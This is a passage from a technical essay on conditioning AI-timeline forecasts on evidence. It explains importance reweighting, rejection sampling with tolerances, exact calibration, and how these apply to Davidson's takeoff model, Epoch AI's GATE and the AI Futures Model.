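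*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the random error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size rather than of N. For a probability p, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p) ÷ effective sample size). The toy model's 0.747, with 10,000 draws, has a standard error of about half a percentage point. With an effective sample size of 100, the error is 5 percentage points for a probability near one half. A sample that size is enough to show that a forecast has moved a long way, but it is too small to estimate a 95th percentile, which would depend on about five draws.

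The effective sample size can also be high by luck, because the formula uses only the draws the computer happened to make. If the next draw could have a weight far larger than all the others, the estimate isn't yet stable. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) test for this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights. With 10,000 draws, they use the largest 300. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is, and in their simulations estimates became unreliable when it exceeded 0.7.

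With fewer than about 2,200 draws, the limit should be stricter. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the limit as 1 − 1 ÷ log₁₀ S, where S is the number of draws, which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100. Vehtari and his co-authors also use the fitted curve to replace the largest weights with smoother ones, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

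### Rejecting with a tolerance

Rejection sampling replaces the likelihood with a tolerance, the largest miss that the forecaster will accept:

1. Draw every parameter from its prior.
2. Run the simulation as far as the date of the observation.
3. Calculate the distance between the simulated value and the observed one.
4. Keep the draw if the distance is no larger than the tolerance. Otherwise discard it.
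5. Run the surviving draws to the end and read the arrival distribution from them, counting each one equally.

This is the basic form of approximate Bayesian computation, which biologists developed for models whose likelihood they could not calculate. A simulation of a population's genes, for example, gives a different result on each run, even with the same parameters, and nobody can write down the probability of each result. Timeline models seldom have this problem, because one set of parameters usually gives one history and the forecaster chooses the error distribution around it. Calculating a likelihood is then about as easy as calculating a distance. Filtering still lets the computer abandon a bad draw early. It's also easy to explain, and readers can see the surviving histories on a graph.

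With a tolerance of 1 OOM, the toy model loses all its draws with g = 0.5 and keeps the other 75%. Among the survivors, two thirds have g = 1 and one third have g = 2, so the chance of arrival within 8 years is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1, or 0.778. The full arrival distributions are:

| Arrival time | Prior | Reweighted | Filtered, tolerance 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| 4 years | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.333 |
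| 8 years | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 16 years | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| 32 years | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0 |

Tightening the tolerance to 0.9 OOMs rejects every draw and leaves no forecast, while loosening it to 2 OOMs keeps every draw and returns the prior's 0.667. The same model and measurement can therefore give 0.667, 0.778 or no forecast, depending on a tolerance that people often choose for convenience.

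### What a tolerance assumes

Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, showed that filtering with a tolerance gives exactly the right posterior if the error is uniform, meaning that every miss up to the tolerance is equally likely and every larger miss is impossible. A forecaster who sets a tolerance is therefore implicitly choosing an error distribution.

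A uniform error of ±δ has a standard deviation of δ ÷ √3. The toy model's tolerance of 1 OOM therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.58, but the researchers reported a standard error of 1. Matching their figure would take a tolerance of 1.73 OOMs, which doesn't change the result here because the slow draws miss by 2 OOMs and the filter still removes them. A normal error would only give them less weight, since a miss of 2 OOMs is about 4.5 times less likely than a miss of 1. The whole gap between 0.778 and 0.747 comes from the filter's sharp edge, which also removes any chance of a 32-year wait.

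Wilkinson thinks a uniform error describes most measurements poorly, and gives an early genetics study as an example. Its researchers kept the simulations that came within about 10% of three summaries of human Y-chromosome data. They in effect assumed that one summary, which they measured at 1.149, was equally likely to have any value from 1.03 to 1.26 but could not be 1.27.

Wilkinson's proof also covers filters that accept each draw with a probability that falls as the miss grows. In *Reconstructing and resampling*, a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, Ashton (2025) divides each draw's weight by the largest weight and keeps the draw with that probability. In the toy model, this keeps all the middle and fast draws and 22% of the slow ones, or 81% of the total. The kept draws have equal weights and give the same 0.747 as reweighting, apart from random noise. Equal weights are useful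 when a plotting program or another model can't handle weighted draws.

But throwing draws away adds noise. Ashton gives formulas for log-normally distributed weights. With 10,000 draws and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log weights, weighting gives an effective sample size of 78% of the draws, while rejection accepts only about 13% of them. Ashton cautions against comparing the two percentages directly, since they measure different things. Still, a forecaster whose software can handle weights has little reason to discard completed draws.

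Forecasters can also set the tolerance by rank, for example by keeping the closest 1% of draws, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation sequential Monte Carlo via random forests* (2024) describes. This lets them choose how many draws survive, but it can hide a model that doesn't fit, because the closest 1% are accepted even if every simulated history is far from the observation. Anyone who filters by rank should therefore report how far the worst accepted draw was from the observation.

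Keeping every draw that gained at least the measured amount, instead of only those close to it, can bias the result badly. In the toy model, only the draws with g = 2 gained at least 3 OOMs, and all of them arrive within 8 years. A forecaster who kept just those draws would report a probability of 100%, when the measurement supports about 75%. An "at least" filter is right only when the evidence is a lower bound, as when a system has passed the hardest test available and nobody knows by how much.

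### When few draws survive

Filtering on a surprising observation leaves few draws. Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues filtered on, so fewer than 40 of 1,000 draws would have been at or above that level. Using several observations makes the problem worse. If each of five unrelated filters passes 30% of the draws, only about one draw in 400 passes all five.

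The forecaster should first check whether the tolerance is narrower than the real measurement error. If it is, widening it to match that error corrects a mistake and has no drawback. Widening it further keeps more draws but pulls the answer back towards the prior. Weighting the draws is a better option, because it makes some use of the near misses. If the effective sample size is still too small, several other methods can help, but none can fix a model that can't produce the observation.

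**More draws.** The number of survivors grows in proportion to the number of draws. If 1% survive and the forecaster wants 1,000, the model must run 100,000 times. Climate scientists use even more draws. *FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set* (2021) started with a million draws of a simple climate model and kept the 2,237 that were consistent with observed warming, ocean heat and carbon dioxide levels, among other constraints. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used these 2,237 versions in its Sixth Assessment Report. A more recent calibration of the same model, *fair calibration data*, goes from 1.6 million draws to 841.

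This is the right choice when a run takes about a second or less. A million one-second runs would take 12 days on a single processor but under three hours on a hundred, because the runs are independent. The forecaster should also store each simulated history in full, so that a new measurement requires new weights but no new simulations. Welch (1996), in *Real Time Estimation of Bayesian Networks*, suggested a similar archive for diagnosing faults in systems such as power plants, where new evidence keeps arriving. In that setting, the archive could often match the accuracy of a conventional simulation that used 10 or even 100 times as many trials.

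**A better proposal distribution.** The computer doesn't have to draw parameters from the prior. It can draw them from another distribution, called the proposal, that favours values likely to match the observation. The weights then correct for the favouritism:

raw weight = likelihood × prior probability ÷ proposal probability

Suppose the computer draws the toy model's three growth rates with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The raw weights become 0.338, 0.505 and 0.505. The posterior does not change, but the effective sample size rises from 85% of the draws to 99%.

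The gain is far greater when the evidence is improbable. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives the example of estimating the average of a standard normal distribution above 5, five standard deviations from its centre. Ten million ordinary draws produce about three values in that region, whereas a large fraction of the draws count if the proposal has a similar shape to the target there. Cheng and Druzdzel (2000), in *AIS-BN*, found much the same in large networks of linked probabilities, with evidence whose probability was as low as 10⁻⁴¹. Their program improved its proposal as it ran, and in most tests its results were orders of magnitude more precise than those of two standard methods. They advise improving the proposal before increasing the number of samples.

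A better proposal is worth building when the forecaster knows which few parameters determine whether a draw fits. If the proposal is too narrow, plausible draws from outside the favoured region will be rare, but any that appear will have enormous weights. Draws from the prior avoid this problem because no weight can exceed the largest possible likelihood. Taking a fifth of the draws from the prior is a simple protection, since it limits the correction factor to five. k̂ is a good check for any remaining instability in the weights.

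**Sequential Monte Carlo.** When many parameters matter together, a good proposal can be hard to guess. *Approximate Bayesian Computation via Population Monte Carlo and Classification* (2018) notes that drawing from the prior usually leads to many rejections, especially in models with many parameters. Sequential Monte Carlo finds a proposal in stages. It filters the first draws with a loose tolerance, makes small random changes to the survivors, runs the model again with the changed values, and filters with a tighter tolerance. At each stage it also weights the draws to correct for no longer sampling from the prior.

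The user has to decide how quickly to tighten the tolerance and when to stop. *Adaptive Approximate Bayesian Computation Tolerance Selection* (Simola, Cisewski-Kehe and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to choose both automatically as the stages proceed. The runs within each stage can go in parallel, so the staged method suits a forecaster with many processors, a slow model and a dozen or more uncertain parameters. The method isn't worth the work for a single observation that 5% of the draws already match.

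**Markov chain Monte Carlo** moves through the parameter values one step at a time. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current draw, runs the model and compares prior × likelihood for the new and old draws. If the new draw's product is higher, the chain moves there. If it's lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and if it doesn't move, it counts the old draw again. In the toy model, a chain at g = 1 that proposes g = 0.5 moves there about one time in nine, because 0.034 ÷ 0.303 is 0.11. Over a long run, the share of steps the chain spends at each value matches the posterior.

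The chain uses few runs on parameter values that fit poorly, so it works well when the posterior is much narrower than the prior. But its steps must run one after another, and neighbouring draws are similar, so 10,000 steps may give only as much information as a few hundred independent draws. A chain can also stay in one region for a long time and miss another that fits just as well. This could happen in a timeline model where either rapid growth in compute or strong feedback from AI research can account for fast progress. A forecaster who is unsure which tolerance to use can run the chain once with a loose tolerance and calculate the results for tighter ones afterwards, as *On the use of approximate Bayesian computation Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) shows.

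An **emulator** is a fast statistical approximation of the model. The forecaster runs the full model a few hundred or a few thousand times, then fits a formula or a neural network that predicts the model's outputs from its parameters. The emulator can make millions of predictions in the time the full model needs for a few runs. An emulator is worth building when one run takes minutes or hours, or when the forecaster expects to condition the same model on many measurements.

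The emulator is least reliable where it was trained on few runs of the full model, and surprising evidence tends to favour those regions. In models with feedback, a small change in one parameter can also bring a milestone forward by years, and an emulator may smooth out these jumps. It's therefore safest to use the emulator to find promising parameter values, then run the full model on them and correct the weights. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) applies a similar idea to differential equation models. It reweights draws from one numerical solution to match a more accurate one, and uses k̂ to check that the two are close enough.

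### Solving for a parameter so that every draw fits

A third method, exact calibration, avoids losing draws. The forecaster samples most parameters at random, then solves for the value of one remaining parameter that makes the simulated history match the observation exactly. Every draw then fits the observation, and all draws keep equal weight. The AI Futures Model uses this method to match its estimate of today's coding uplift.

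In the toy model, exact calibration means solving 2g = 3, so every draw gets a growth rate of 1.5 OOMs per year. The three distances then take 2.7, 5.3 and 10.7 years. The chance of arrival within 8 years is 0.667, which matches the prior only by coincidence. No draw takes longer than 11 years, whereas reweighting leaves a 25% chance of a wait of 16 years or more. The measurement was too rough to rule out growth of 1 or 2 OOMs per year, and exact calibration ignores that uncertainty.

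Some measurements that forecasters would like to use are at least as rough. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered estimates of coding uplift ranging from 1.04, in a METR study that probably understated it, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. They also published a simple extrapolation in which uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated, and full coding automation arrives when uplift reaches 20. Starting that extrapolation from 4 instead of 1.04 brings the automation date forward by about two and a half years.

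The forecaster can restore the measurement error by giving each draw its own target. In the toy model, the computer would pick each target at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, then solve for the growth rate that reproduces it. The growth rates would then have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But the prior for g would still not affect the result, so anything the forecaster knew about growth before the measurement would be lost.

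Exact calibration can retain implausible draws. Suppose the toy model's growth is the sum of growth in computing power and growth in algorithmic efficiency. In three equally likely draws, computing power grows by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3 OOMs per year. To match the observed total of 1.5, algorithmic efficiency must grow by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 OOMs per year, respectively. If the prior for algorithmic progress is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the third draw's value of 0.2 is two standard deviations below the mean. Exact calibration still gives that draw a weight of one third.

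To correct this, the forecaster can weight each draw by the prior probability density of its solved value. The three weights become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. When the solved parameter isn't simply one term of a sum, the forecaster must also multiply each weight by how much the solved value changes for a small change in the observation. With both corrections, exact calibration gives the same answer as reweighting would if the measurement had no error. It therefore works well for very precise measurements, where an ordinary filter would reject nearly every draw.

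## Conditioning Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both link investment, AI progress and automation in a feedback loop. Davidson wrote rules for how quickly investment grows, while GATE calculates the investment that would make people best off. Data on actual spending therefore mean something different in each model.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI progress by the effective compute of the largest training run:

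effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

At each time step, the program works out what share of tasks an AI trained with that much effective compute could do. It then uses that share to calculate how much each of the three factors grows before the next step.

Spending depends on investors, who Davidson assumes "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. From then on, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

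Research raises the other two factors. In Davidson's formulas, which he fitted to historical data, progress depends on all research spending to date. Each doubling of that total gives about five doublings of computation per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

Two numbers link effective compute to automation. The first is the compute required for artificial general intelligence (AGI), Davidson's term for AI that could readily perform every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, with 2020 algorithms. The second is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the compute required for AGI to the compute required to automate 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, so AI could automate 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP.

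Automation then speeds up research. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, human researchers can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles the work done on each. AI may also do far more of the automated work than people used to, but the tasks left to people limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for that limit, automating a share x of tasks multiplies research input by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. That is 2 to 8 times for half of the tasks, and 1.25 to 1.95 times for a fifth. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it can hold research back however much AI labour is available.

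With best-guess values, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about twelve years if AI doesn't help, and about five if it does.

### The parameters and how the program samples them

Davidson moved each parameter across its range while holding the others fixed to see which matter most. The AGI requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed in order by the gap, the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Davidson also lists how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks slow research down, and how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

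The published Monte Carlo run has 10,000 draws. Most parameters have a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. The program is equally likely to sample between the conservative value and the best guess or between the best guess and the aggressive value, and it samples uniformly on a logarithmic scale within each interval. No draw can fall outside the range, so conditioning cannot move a parameter beyond it, whatever the evidence. The instructions for the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, instead describe the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. Anyone rerunning the model should check which description applies, because surprising evidence favours extreme values, which the two descriptions treat differently.

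The AGI requirement has its own distribution, which Davidson adapted from the Bio Anchors report. The program also correlates parameters, so fast investment growth in one area of AI tends to come with fast growth in the others, and a high AGI requirement tends to come with a wide gap. Davidson suspects the correlations are too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common.

Davidson had already conditioned this run on one observation, that AI could not yet do much of the world's work. The program redraws any sample which implies that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development (R&D). This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, because a low AGI requirement combined with a wide gap would imply that substantial automation was already possible.

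Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, the program keeps the AGI requirement and redraws only the other parameters. Davidson chose this because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its requirements for the absence of transformative AI, so rejecting low ones again would count the same evidence twice. But low-requirement draws fail the test more often than others, so ordinary rejection would discard more of them, while Davidson's method keeps them all and gives them narrower gaps. Unless the earlier adjustment was large enough, the published run has too many draws with a low AGI requirement and a short takeoff.

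### AGI has not arrived

Epoch AI put a summary of the 10,000 draws on the model's website. These are the columns that matter for conditioning:

| Percentile | AI could automate 20% of AI R&D | AGI | Years from 20% to 100% of AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2024.2 | 2025.2 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 2026.8 | 2029.1 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2028.9 | 2032.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2036.7 | 2043.2 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2055.5 | 2070.6 | 9.6 |
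| 90% | 2082.2 | 2100 or later | 14.6 |

AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by December 2026, so every draw that put it earlier drops out. If a fraction F of the draws drops out, then

new quantile q = old quantile F + q(1 − F)

Interpolating between the 1st and 10th percentiles gives an F of about 4.9%, so the new median is the old 52.5th percentile. Linear interpolation between the published 50th and 80th percentiles gives a date of 2045.4 for that percentile. This is probably slightly too late, since the dates spread out further past the median, so 2045 is a reasonable rounded figure. The 10th percentile moves from 2029.1 to about 2030.5. These updated dates are interpolations from the table, not model outputs.

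The two-year shift from the evidence is small for this model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a median of 2045 before any update, so two published versions of the result also differ by two years.

Non-arrival also does little to settle disagreements about the AGI requirement. Davidson ran the model a second time with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations, and the median date for full automation of cognitive work moved from 2043 to 2033.7. Dropping the draws that reached full automation by December 2026 removes about 10% of this aggressive run and moves its median to about 2035. Non-arrival by then had a probability of about 90% under the aggressive run and 96% under the main one, so it only slightly favours the main run.

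### If AI could already automate a fifth of AI research

Suppose that by December 2026 AI could also readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D. The 10th percentile for that milestone in the table is 2026.8, so only about 10.5% of the draws had reached it. We have to exclude the 4.9% of draws that had also reached AGI, since they contradict what we know. AI that can do everything can presumably do a fifth of AI research, so those draws are all among the 10.5%, and removing them leaves about 5.6% of the draws, or 560 out of 10,000.

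AGI would come much sooner in these draws than in the full run, but their median AGI date can't be calculated from the table. Each column sorts the draws separately, so the draw at the 10th percentile for research automation may be anywhere in the AGI column. Even the medians don't sum to the published figure. The median date for 20% of AI R&D plus the median wait from 20% to 100% gives 2041.0, while the published median for 100% is 2042.9.

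Two invented draws show what is missing:

| | Draw F | Draw G |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for AGI | 10^30 | 10^36 |
| Gap | 2 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Requirement for 20% automation | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| Wait from 20% to AGI at 1 OOM per year | 2 years | 8 years |

F and G reach 20% automation at the same effective compute, so both would pass the filter. The new median depends on how many of the remaining runs resemble F and how many resemble G.

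The separate quantiles allow a median AGI date for the 560 survivors anywhere from about 2028 to around 2050. The early date assumes the survivors are the draws with the earliest possible AGI dates after December 2026, and the late date assumes they are the draws with the longest waits from 20% to 100% of AI R&D. The early end is more plausible, because draws that automate research this soon probably have low AGI requirements. Davidson's aggressive run also has low requirements, and its median wait from 20% to 100% is 3.7 years. Counting from 2026 gives a date of around 2030, but this is only a guess about the survivors.

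Running the code would replace the guess with a calculation. One command starts the Monte Carlo analysis. The forecaster would save each draw's parameters and milestone dates as a row, keep the rows with 20% research automation before December 2026 and AGI after that date, and take their median AGI date. With 560 rows left, the standard error on a probability near one half would be about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate the median. The forecaster could also use these rows to see how the requirement and the gap had changed.

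### Whether AI has reached that threshold

In Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it, and there is enough computing power to replace the people who now do the work. The tasks include designing chips and writing software.

Nobody measures the share of research tasks that AI could automate, but Davidson gives a way to estimate it from the pace of progress. Automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D would speed up progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% would speed it up about 1.8 times. Linear interpolation between these points gives a share of about 36% for the AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's study of Anthropic. If AI caused only half of the faster progress that METR measured, the acceleration would be 1.45 and the share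 about 26%. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, a total speed-up of 1.1, would put the share well below 20%.

METR found that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. This doesn't count against the milestone, because AI could automate a fifth of the tasks without being able to do the hardest ones. A stronger reason for doubt is that METR studied software research at one leading company, while the simulated milestone covers both software and hardware research across the whole field. Anthropic has probably passed 20% for its own software work, but the evidence for the milestone as Davidson defines it is much weaker.

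So it's better to reweight the draws than to filter them. Of the draws that remain after removing those with AGI before December 2026, 5.9% had reached the research milestone. If METR's findings are five times as probable in a world that has reached the milestone as in one that hasn't, that share rises to 24%. If they are twenty times as probable, it rises to 56%. A filter would raise it to 100%, as if the evidence left no doubt.

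Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold gain per year, or a doubling every four to five months. Davidson knew that measured progress was faster but chose a slow rate, expecting algorithms for AGI to improve more slowly than algorithms for narrow tasks. He estimated that faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. A forecaster who conditions on the measured rate should therefore state how much of it carries over to AGI and check that the sampled range includes the resulting rate.

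### A disputed formula for the easier tasks

The program needs a requirement for every share of tasks, but the user enters only the AGI requirement and the gap. A formula in the code fills in the rest. It spaces the other levels in proportion to the gap, including the levels below 20%. Here are the results, in powers of ten, for Davidson's best guess and for a case in which the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute while the requirement for 20% stays the same:

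| Share of tasks automated | Best guess | Harder AGI, same 20% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |

Making the hardest tasks harder has also made the easiest ones easier, so investors' "wake-up" comes about two and a half years earlier. Critics object that someone may have good reason to expect the last tasks to be very hard without changing their mind about the first ones. They suggest fixing the levels below 20% relative to the 20% level. In the harder case, this keeps the timing of early automation unchanged and lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 to 11 years.

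Davidson replies that whatever makes tasks differ greatly in difficulty above the 20% level probably does the same below it. This is a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the early tasks, but it is a problem when a forecaster conditions on an early milestone, such as automation of 5% of tasks. Reweighting then favours draws with wide gaps, partly because of the formula that every draw shares. The only way to find out how much this matters is to run the model with both versions and compare the posteriors.

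The size of the gap is disputed. A reviewer argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that some of Davidson's evidence gives only a minimum for the gap. For example, language models seem to need about 4 OOMs more compute for some benchmarks than for others, and jobs across the economy vary more than benchmarks do. Averaging such minimums with other estimates would underestimate the gap. If the reviewer is right, more draws should look like G in the earlier example, and early automation of research is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

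The same reviewer proposed starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade. Davidson probably chose some parameters with that decade in mind, so a bad fit would be much more informative than a good one. The reviewer also suggested writing down the model's earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, and checking them then.

### How GATE works

In GATE, a social planner (an imaginary decision-maker) chooses how to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, so the model has no rule for how quickly investment grows. The planner also splits AI spending between chips, hardware research and software research, and splits computing power between training AI and running it. Training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and running it supplies "digital workers" for those tasks.

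The planner's aim is to maximise the welfare of a typical household over all future time. In symbols, this is the sum over time of

e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption at time t, β is the rate at which the household discounts the future, g is population growth, and η sets how strongly it prefers steady consumption. A high η means that extra consumption is worth much less to people who are already rich. Spending on AI is therefore an output of the model, which depends on every assumption about technology and about what people want.

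In its documentation, Epoch AI divides the parameters into three groups:

| Group | Some default values |
|---|---|
| AI and compute | 10^36.5 operations to automate all tasks, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41; automation starts to rise at about 10^30.5 |
| Technology and R&D | Returns to research of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software; algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, with a range from 100 to 10^12 |
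| General economics | Discount rate of 5% a year; η of 1.45; world output of $110 trillion at the start |

In Epoch AI's experience, GATE's results depend most on the two automation thresholds and the two returns to research. Each run uses one set of values and gives one scenario, so to get a prior, the forecaster has to turn the documented ranges into distributions and sample from them. Epoch AI says that the model's predictions are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and recommends the model more for its general patterns than for its numbers.

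By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually automate every task. An optional add-on instead gives the planner several possible curves relating compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but each levels off at a different share of tasks. When automation passes the level where a curve flattens, the planner rules out that curve and raises the probabilities of the others.

The planner's update is rejection sampling inside the model, because it discards the automation curves that progress has ruled out. In Epoch AI's example, the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once automation passes one half, the formula in *GATE* gives the two remaining curves probabilities of 60% and 40%. The online documentation instead splits the discarded curve's 50 percentage points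 equally between them, which gives 55% and 45%. The formula is right, because Bayes' rule keeps the ratio between the remaining curves at three to two.

The add-on doesn't condition GATE on real data. The planner learns from the simulated economy, and its beliefs affect only how much it invests. The true curve is always the highest one the user entered.

### Observed investment

At its launch in March 2025, *GATE* immediately assigned about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Epoch AI's own estimate of actual spending in 2024 was about $200 billion. Even if spending reached $1 trillion a year in 2025 or 2026, five times that estimate, the $25 trillion figure would be 25 times too high.

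Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of their work. Achieving it even a few years sooner can justify huge costs today, so GATE's planner invests heavily long before AI produces much.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap between simulated and actual spending. They ran GATE with an option that lowers the returns to research, because companies can't capture all the benefits of the research they fund, but initial investment hardly changed. When they also gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still more than $16 trillion.

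Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons why real investors spend less, including that they fear future regulation or taxes, are unsure what robots will cost, and tend to assume that the future will be like the past. GATE could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation matters most, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

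A forecaster who ignored these explanations would draw a very strong conclusion from observed spending. Suppose that in an easy draw of GATE, invented for illustration, AI is cheap to develop and the planner spends $25 trillion a year, while in a hard draw, also invented, the planner spends $5 trillion. If actual spending is $1 trillion and the forecaster allows a log-normal error of 0.3 OOMs, that spending is about 3,400 times as likely under the hard draw as under the easy one, and the arrival dates move much later.

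Now suppose the forecaster allows that real investors may spend much less than an ideal planner would, by a factor with a median of ten and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The same observation then favours the hard draw by only 1.03 to one. Nearly all of the apparent evidence about technology came from assuming that companies behave like the planner. The forecaster has no good data on the size of this factor, so we can learn very little from spending about how hard AI is to develop.

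The same observation is easier to use in Davidson's model, because its investment rules don't assume that anyone has chosen the best possible level of spending. The forecaster can give more weight to the draws in which investment has grown at the observed rate. This changes the estimate of the AGI requirement mostly through the correlation that Davidson put between the requirement and investment growth.

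### What a forecaster can do with GATE

Every draw of GATE requires its own optimisation. The program starts with a plan for all future spending and improves it step by step until further changes no longer raise welfare. If this took one minute, 10,000 draws would take about a week on a single processor, so an emulator could be worth building. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the model, Greenblatt reported that simulations on the website were slow and one never finished.

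The optimiser can also settle on a poor plan, so a draw might match the observations, or fail to, because of a numerical error. Epoch AI suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether the results change a lot. A forecaster should do this for the draws with the largest weights, since they determine the posterior.

The planner's early investment also raises the simulated stock of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the growth of the economy, so conditioning on any of these instead of spending would still mostly select draws that keep investment low. For example, the default run has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

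GATE also has no obvious counterpart to METR's measurement. Software research in the model speeds up when the planner spends more on it, and no separate quantity represents the help that researchers get from AI. Greenblatt objected that the model in effect ignores AI that is much faster or better than people, and found its 95th-percentile scenario far less aggressive than his own median. If that kind of AI drives rapid progress, filtering for fast progress would have to select draws with high spending instead, and so would attribute the progress to the wrong cause.

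*GATE* suggests adjusting the parameters until the model matches current spending on compute. Different adjustments could produce the same spending today but very different arrival dates for full automation. For example, raising the discount rate lowers spending without making AI any harder to develop, while raising the requirement for full automation increases the spending needed to reach it.

Another option is to enter actual spending for the years that have passed and let the planner choose spending from 2027 onwards. The simulated technology can then be compared fairly with real data. But the planner would immediately raise spending to trillions of dollars, and the arrival dates would again be too early. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to limit how quickly investment can grow, which would give GATE an investment rule much like Davidson's.

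## How the AI Futures Model is fitted to current measurements

The AI Futures Model calculates how quickly a leading AI company's software improves as AI takes over more of the research. The forecaster enters a projection of how much compute and how many staff the company will have, and the model does not simulate investors or the wider economy. Present-day measurements of AI ability set some of the model's parameters.

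### From coding labour to effective compute

The program treats coding as a large set of tasks, from easy to hard. As effective compute grows, AI becomes able to do more of them. A summary of the equations in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the labour on each task as

G = human labour + η × compute used to run coding AIs

where η measures how efficiently AI does that task. It is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, and it keeps growing after that. The program then combines all the tasks into total coding labour, L:

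L = (average of G^−2 over all tasks)^(−1/2)

The power of −2 gives the most weight to the tasks with the least labour, so plentiful work on easy tasks can't make up for a shortage on hard ones. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half of the tasks, the human coders can double their labour on the rest, as in Davidson's model. The coding uplift, which is the ratio of L with AI to L without it, is then 2.8.

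An Automated Coder (AC) only has to match the human coders when it works alone, yet in the median case the model has an uplift of 32 by the time AC arrives. This is because people and AI are good at different tasks. As an invented example, suppose AI has unlimited labour for 90% of the tasks, but on each of the others supplies only 0.32 times the labour that the human coders would if they spread themselves evenly over all the tasks. Alone, this AI gives an L of 1, the same as the human coders alone. If the coders join it and work only on the remaining 10%, they put ten times as much labour into each of those tasks as they would if spread evenly, and L rises to about 33. This result is close to the model's 32 only by coincidence.

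Thirty coders working side by side get less done than one coder working thirty times as fast, so the program takes roughly the square root of L. It combines the result with the computing power available for experiments:

X = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is experiment throughput, N is the square root of L, and K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. The parameter α sets the relative importance of N and K, and ρ is −0.155 at the median, so labour and compute can only partly replace each other. The modelers estimate with 90% confidence that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of between 2 and 201. If that factor is 20, near the geometric middle of the range, and experiment compute stays the same, a coding uplift of 32 multiplies throughput by only 1.8.

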